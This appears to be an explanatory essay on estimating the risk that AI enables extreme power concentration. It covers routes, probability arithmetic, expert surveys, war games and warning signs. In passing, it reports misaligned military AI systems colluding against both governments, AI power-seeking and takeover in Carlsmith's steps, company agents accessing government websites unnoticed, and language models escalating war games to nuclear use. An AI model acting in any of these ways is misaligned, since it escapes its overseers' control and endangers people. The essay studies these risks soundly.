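Even a finished invention has little effect until people use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the transformation will go only as fast as people and organisations change. If AI designs a drug in a week, for example, clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to look for ways to make drug testing faster and more efficient, rather than treat the delays as permanent or assume that superintelligence will remove them. This develops the view Narayanan and Kapoor set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

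They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended tasks where it can't. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, AI will take longer to speed up its own development than its results in mathematics suggest.

The best reply is that AI may not need existing organisations to change, because it can run its own. A hospital takes years to retrain its doctors and rewrite its procedures, but a new company whose workers are all AI has nobody to retrain. Binder argues that AGI would spread more like an influx of skilled workers, who can start the day they arrive, than like cars or trains. Existing organisations that compete with AI-run ones would then have to adapt or close.

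That reply works well for companies that sell software to each other. But to build a power station, an AI-run company would still need land, permits, a bank and a grid connection, and the organisations that provide them employ people. The trials of AI-run shops also suggest that today's systems are poor managers, though that could change quickly.

Legal delays are weaker protection against someone who is willing to break the law. A general who wants to use a new weapon against parliament doesn't have to wait for a regulator as a drug company does. The general still has to build the weapon and test it, so physical delays protect against plotters even where permits and trials may not.

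### When rivals combine

Kokotajlo (2019) disputes the common view that no single AI project could dominate because others would join forces against the leader. International relations scholars call this response "balancing", and history has plenty of examples of it succeeding and failing.

Napoleon's opponents failed to unite against him at first, but later did. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while he defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. The next year he defeated Prussia while Austria stayed out. In 1813 Austria, Prussia, Russia and Sweden fought him together, with British money, and he abdicated the following April. By 1813 the threat was obvious, and he had lost most of an army in Russia. His opponents were able to recover from their earlier mistakes because defeat had taken territory and money from them but had not destroyed them.

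Threatened parties band together when they can see the danger, expect others to join and still have something to fight or bargain with. But each is tempted to leave the effort and risk to the others. Suppose the leader's AI is eight times as capable as each of its ten rivals' systems. Together the rivals outmatch the leader by ten to eight, but if three stay out, the remaining seven lose. Capabilities may not add up like this, though. Ten weaker AI systems might never find a flaw that one much better system finds in an afternoon.

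A coalition that could win may also hesitate because its members fear it would later split and leave some of them behind. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can combine and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that no coalition form at all. But members who share an ideology may trust each other not to split, and a single country can stop its own citizens from breaking away.

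Balancing could fail in a new way if both sides rely on AI to defend them. Cotra points out that misaligned systems in the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different aims. Anyone who relied on the rivalry between the two governments to keep AI in check would then overestimate how safe they were.

Rivals that can catch up with the leader don't need to form an alliance. OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, for anyone to download. Forethought thinks that OpenAI's announcement alone, which included a graph showing that the model improved when it had more time to think, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a leader's commercial model. In late 2026 the best downloadable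 models are still only some months behind the best commercial ones. The leaders' real advantage may be larger, because they have stronger systems that they have not released.

Rivals might not be able to keep up with a much faster leader by copying it. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying and leaks happen at a human pace, so they would not speed up a hundredfold because the leader's research did. This is a good reason not to rely on the catch-up times of the past two years. But the argument assumes that only people would do the copying, and a rival three months behind would have very capable AI of its own. Chips are harder to copy at any speed, because a country that has the design still needs a factory that can make them.

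### Opponents move, and so do obstacles

Assessors can go wrong by assuming that opponents won't respond. Suppose a company needs an uncontested lead for 24 months to build its own robot industry, and each month there is a 20% chance that a rival catches up or the government steps in. The company's chance of finishing is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%. An assessor who checked only whether the plan was technically possible might have judged it likely to succeed.

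The opposite mistake is to assume that today's obstacles will last. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that agents had trouble with long tasks, but by the end of the year this was no longer much of an obstacle. If better AI cut the company's plan from 24 months to 6, the plan's chance of success would rise from 0.5% to 0.8⁶, or 26%, against the same opponents.

AI's own weaknesses are likely to be the first obstacles to disappear, since developers are constantly working on them. Removing other obstacles may require someone with authority to change a law, or someone to build more power stations. For each obstacle, an assessor should therefore ask who could remove it, how long that would take and whether opponents would notice.

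## Combine the routes into an estimate

After examining all seven routes for a particular actor, an assessor can then estimate how likely it is that at least one succeeds. This depends on how likely each route is to succeed and how the routes are connected.

### Steps multiply and routes add

A route succeeds only if every step on it does, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose an AI company has four routes to control over a government, and each has three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Each route then has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4% chance of success. The 0.4 must be the chance that the second step succeeds given that the first has, which may be very different from its chance today.

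The company needs only one of the routes to succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.96⁴, or 85%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 15%. Adding the four 4% probabilities gives 16%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where more than one route succeeds.

Real routes usually have something in common. All four might start with the company pulling far ahead of its rivals, or end with the army standing aside:

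| How the four routes are linked | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 15% |
| Same first step (0.5) | 14% |
| Same last step (0.2) | 12% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 4% |

These links matter even more when we decide what to protect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that blocking a step one route depends on lowers the risk from that route only, so it recommends checking for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before judging the overall risk. Closing one of four independent routes lowers the total from 15% to 12%, but if all four share a last step, making that step impossible lowers the total to zero.

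A shared cause has the opposite effect on the steps within one route. Suppose an assessor gives each of three steps a 50% chance because they don't know whether a country's institutions are strong or weak. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But if each step has a 20% chance in a country with strong institutions and an 80% chance in one with weak institutions, and both kinds are equally likely, the chance that all three steps succeed is (0.2³ + 0.8³) ÷ 2, or 26%. Weak courts and weak parliaments tend to occur in the same places, so multiplying average probabilities can make a route look about half as likely as it is.

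Two routes can also describe the same event. "A president uses AI soldiers" and "a president allies with an AI company" might be the same coup. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts power concentration scenarios into eight categories, based on whether somebody intends the outcome, whether they have the authority to use the AI for that purpose, and whether people approve the decisive actions. If an assessor puts each scenario in only one category and estimates how likely the first successful attempt is to fall into each, they can add the probabilities without double counting.

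### When one route pays for another

An actor that gets rich but fails to turn its money directly into control may still be able to use the money on other routes. In the four-route example, suppose the first route is money. The company has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of becoming very rich, and then a 20% chance of turning its wealth directly into control. Suppose also that being rich raises the chance of completing the last step on each of the other three routes from 20% to 60%, because the company can pay for lobbyists and engineers. The chance that at least one route succeeds then rises from 15% to 18%.

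That is more than the simple sum of 16%, which should have been an upper limit. The sum is too low because each of the three other routes has a 5.6% chance, rather than 4%, once the company's possible wealth is included. Someone who studied the routes one at a time would have missed this increase.

The chain can continue if money buys allies in parliament and those allies grant legal authority that brings in more money. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar loop in gradual disempowerment, where companies use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in ways that make them richer still. An assessor can look for these links by asking what the actor would have gained after completing only part of a route.

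Progress on one route can also make another harder. A company that becomes very rich attracts antitrust scrutiny, and one whose AI breaks into other people's computers may lose government contracts it relies on. Some links between routes should therefore lower the combined estimate.

### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer who posts as nonplus, gives the most specific recent estimate of power concentration. It appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026 and puts the chance that a group of fewer than 25 people ends up controlling the future at roughly 23%, if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably carry out their controllers' intentions. The ranges around the figure are wide, and it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

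More than half of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Parliament and the courts no longer constrain its ruler, so most of the remaining obstacles are abroad, including other countries' control of chipmaking. The other large route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, in which each removes the other's main obstacle.

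Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. The 8% is therefore sensitive to a single judgement. If it is based on the government failing to stop such a company one time in five, someone who thinks the government would fail two times in five should roughly double the estimate, because every company-led route faces that obstacle. *New 80k problem profile* notes that people who worry about power grabs disagree about whether company heads or heads of state are the greater danger.

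Readers who doubt either of the estimate's two assumptions have to adjust it. For example, someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 60% chance of being reliably obedient if it does, would lower the 23% estimate to 0.8 × 0.6 × 23%, or 11%. They would also need a separate estimate for misaligned AI. If they think misaligned superintelligence would take over half the time, that adds 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%, for a total of 27%. The two numbers can be added because the first covers only cases where AI obeys its controllers and the second only cases where it doesn't.

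*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a much higher figure, a more than 50% chance that the current path leads to stable autocracy by default. That estimate relies on a simulation in which the chance to intervene ends around 2027, and its author expects to be wrong in specific ways. The two figures don't directly conflict, because an autocracy can have more than 25 people in charge and a default can change if people act.

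### What expert panels expect

Surveys more often cover deaths than power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which would not include a bloodless coup. The median expert put the chance at 10% if AI progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and at 2% if progress is slow.

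One of the panel's questions is closer to power concentration. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies turn authoritarian by 2040. When the question doesn't assume rapid progress, the experts expect little change. This outcome is much weaker than 25 people controlling the future, because it counts even if AI didn't cause it, and an ordinary authoritarian government can still lose power later.

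To get an overall probability from the 25%, an assessor needs to multiply it by the chance of rapid progress. An earlier report from the same panel gave a figure of 23% that could be mistaken for this chance. According to a correction quoted in *Introducing LEAP*, the 23% was the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would describe 2030 as closest to the rapid scenario. Multiplying it by 25% would therefore produce a meaningless number.

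The panel may also be too cautious about AI's abilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The AI-assisted proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. This early success is a reason to take the panel's rapid scenario seriously, though one success doesn't discredit a 60% forecast.

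Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that other forecasters' median predictions of 2025 scores on AI capability tests were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave "extremely bad" outcomes from AI a probability of more than 10%. Their accuracy on test scores is little evidence that they are right about this risk, because nobody has yet been able to check those estimates.

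Broad definitions explain some of the highest estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study that asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. The experts gave power centralisation a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions. But losses of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so events much milder than a takeover would qualify.

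Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject a similar question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who expect a disaster are more likely to attend a talk about it, but the slightly different wording and the considerable progress in AI between the two surveys may also explain some of the gap.

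Averaging the experts' estimates does not solve this, because the result depends heavily on the formula used. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The ordinary average of those figures is 10%, while the geometric mean, which averages ratios, is 1.5%. The first is more than six times the second, so it is more honest to report both groups' figures.

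### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known stepwise estimate in 2021, for the risk that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and understands its situation well enough becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
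| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had raised the overall figure to more than 10% by 2022. Small increases in the individual steps are enough to double the estimate. For example, adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result from 5% to 12%.

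The structure is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Somebody who doubts that AI will seek power can lower the fourth number and leave the rest unchanged. The structure is weaker for judging power because the fifth step combines every route (money, armies, hacking and human allies), and everything that might block those routes, into a single estimate of 40%.

### What war games can find

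In war games, people act out a crisis instead of assigning it a probability. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several years of rapid progress. Races between the teams repeatedly made the world less stable, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding disaster. Players often reached international agreements that proved fragile. Theft of AI systems mattered more than many players had expected.

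Another group of researchers that year had five language models, all now long out of date, play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

None of this gives a probability. If 30 of 43 games ended in a race, that would not mean a 70% chance of a race, because the designers decided how fast AI improved and what the players could do. If the rules made spying always work, the results would change. Players also know they won't be arrested for what they do in the game. Written scenarios don't give probabilities either, and RAND presents its scenarios for a world with AGI as a way to stimulate policymakers' thinking.

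Games are good for finding a step or an actor that the assessor forgot. If the team playing the finance ministry keeps stopping the coup by freezing salaries, the assessor should find out whether a real finance ministry could do that.

A vivid scenario can make an outcome seem too likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone.

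### How estimates go wrong

Breaking a route into many steps can make it look much less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. A 50% chance at each gave Trump a 2% chance overall, and he won the nomination. One failed forecast is weak evidence against the method, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecast assumed, so his odds at the fifth should be higher. Long chains also tend to leave out ways of skipping a step. For example, an AI company that can't win over a regulator may not need to if parliament abolishes the regulator.

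Historical comparisons usually make the estimate too high, because people remember successes such as the conquest of Mexico. Suppose 100 small expeditions tried to conquer large states and five succeeded. Historians write about all five successes but only one in ten of the failures. A reader then finds five successes and about ten failures, and concludes that such expeditions succeed a third of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

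The example of the East India Company has the same problem. The Company of Scotland, chartered in 1695, also had the right to found colonies. It started one in Panama in 1698 and abandoned it in 1700 after disease, hunger and a Spanish siege. A better method is to choose the cases before looking at how they ended, for instance by listing every European trading company chartered in the seventeenth century and counting how many came to govern a large population.

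Historical records also omit some successes. An official who gradually made a king dependent on him may never have tried to take the throne, so nobody recorded a seizure of power. An assessor who counts only open attempts therefore learns little about delegated decisions or agenda control.

Counting one friction twice makes a route look harder than it is. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of escaping the regulator's notice and a 30% chance of avoiding defeat in court, and an assessor multiplies these to get a 9% chance of getting past both. If the courts act only when the regulator brings a case, a company that escapes the regulator also escapes the courts, so its chance is at least 30%. Before multiplying, an assessor should ask whether each obstacle would still work if the one before it had failed.

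### Signs that an obstacle is weakening

An estimate made in December 2026 may be out of date by spring, so it helps to decide in advance what would change it. For each route, someone outside the company or agency should be able to check the sign, or require the people inside to publish it:

| Route | Main friction | Sign that it is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Customers can go elsewhere | A government keeps a supplier on worse terms because it has no replacement |
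| Armed force | Soldiers can refuse | Fewer people have to cooperate before armed machines can move in the capital |
| Computer intrusion | Victims notice intruders and remove them | More victims learn of a break-in from outsiders, months later |
| Delegated decisions | Staff can still do the work | Staff decide fewer cases on each unannounced day without the AI |
| Agenda control | Rival sources offer other options | Competing proposals increasingly come from the same AI model |
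| Persuasion | Few people discuss politics with AI | The share of chatbot conversations about voting rises well above 0.5% |
| Human allies | Independent bodies can expose and punish a deal | Regulators lose the power to inspect or fine AI companies |

*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed the websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that the company had not noticed. This suggests that the friction on computer intrusion may be weak, though one case can't show a trend.

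Görgen also describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed on 29 September. It leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. This is a warning sign for the route through human allies, but a weaker one than abolishing a regulator. The Trump administration had restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, so it was still willing to act against a company.

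Another warning sign, relevant to several routes, is that a few people have much better AI than anyone outside can use or test. Forethought expects that company heads or officials could demand such exclusive access on grounds of security or productivity. *The coup that arrived early* argues that Project Glasswing already fits this description, because a small coalition controls access to strong hacking skills, however good its intentions. The comparison is fair on access, but Glasswing's partners are separate organisations that could expose each other, and they use the model to repair software. It would be much more worrying if a company refused to let outside auditors test its best internal model.

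A sign should change the estimate by a definite amount. In the four-route example, suppose the last step is the army standing aside, with a probability of 0.2. Then suppose we learn that armed machines now need far fewer people. If that is three times as likely in a country where the army would stand aside as in one where it wouldn't, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.43. If only one of four independent routes depends on the army, the total rises from 15% to 19%. If all four depend on it, the total rises from 12% to 25%.
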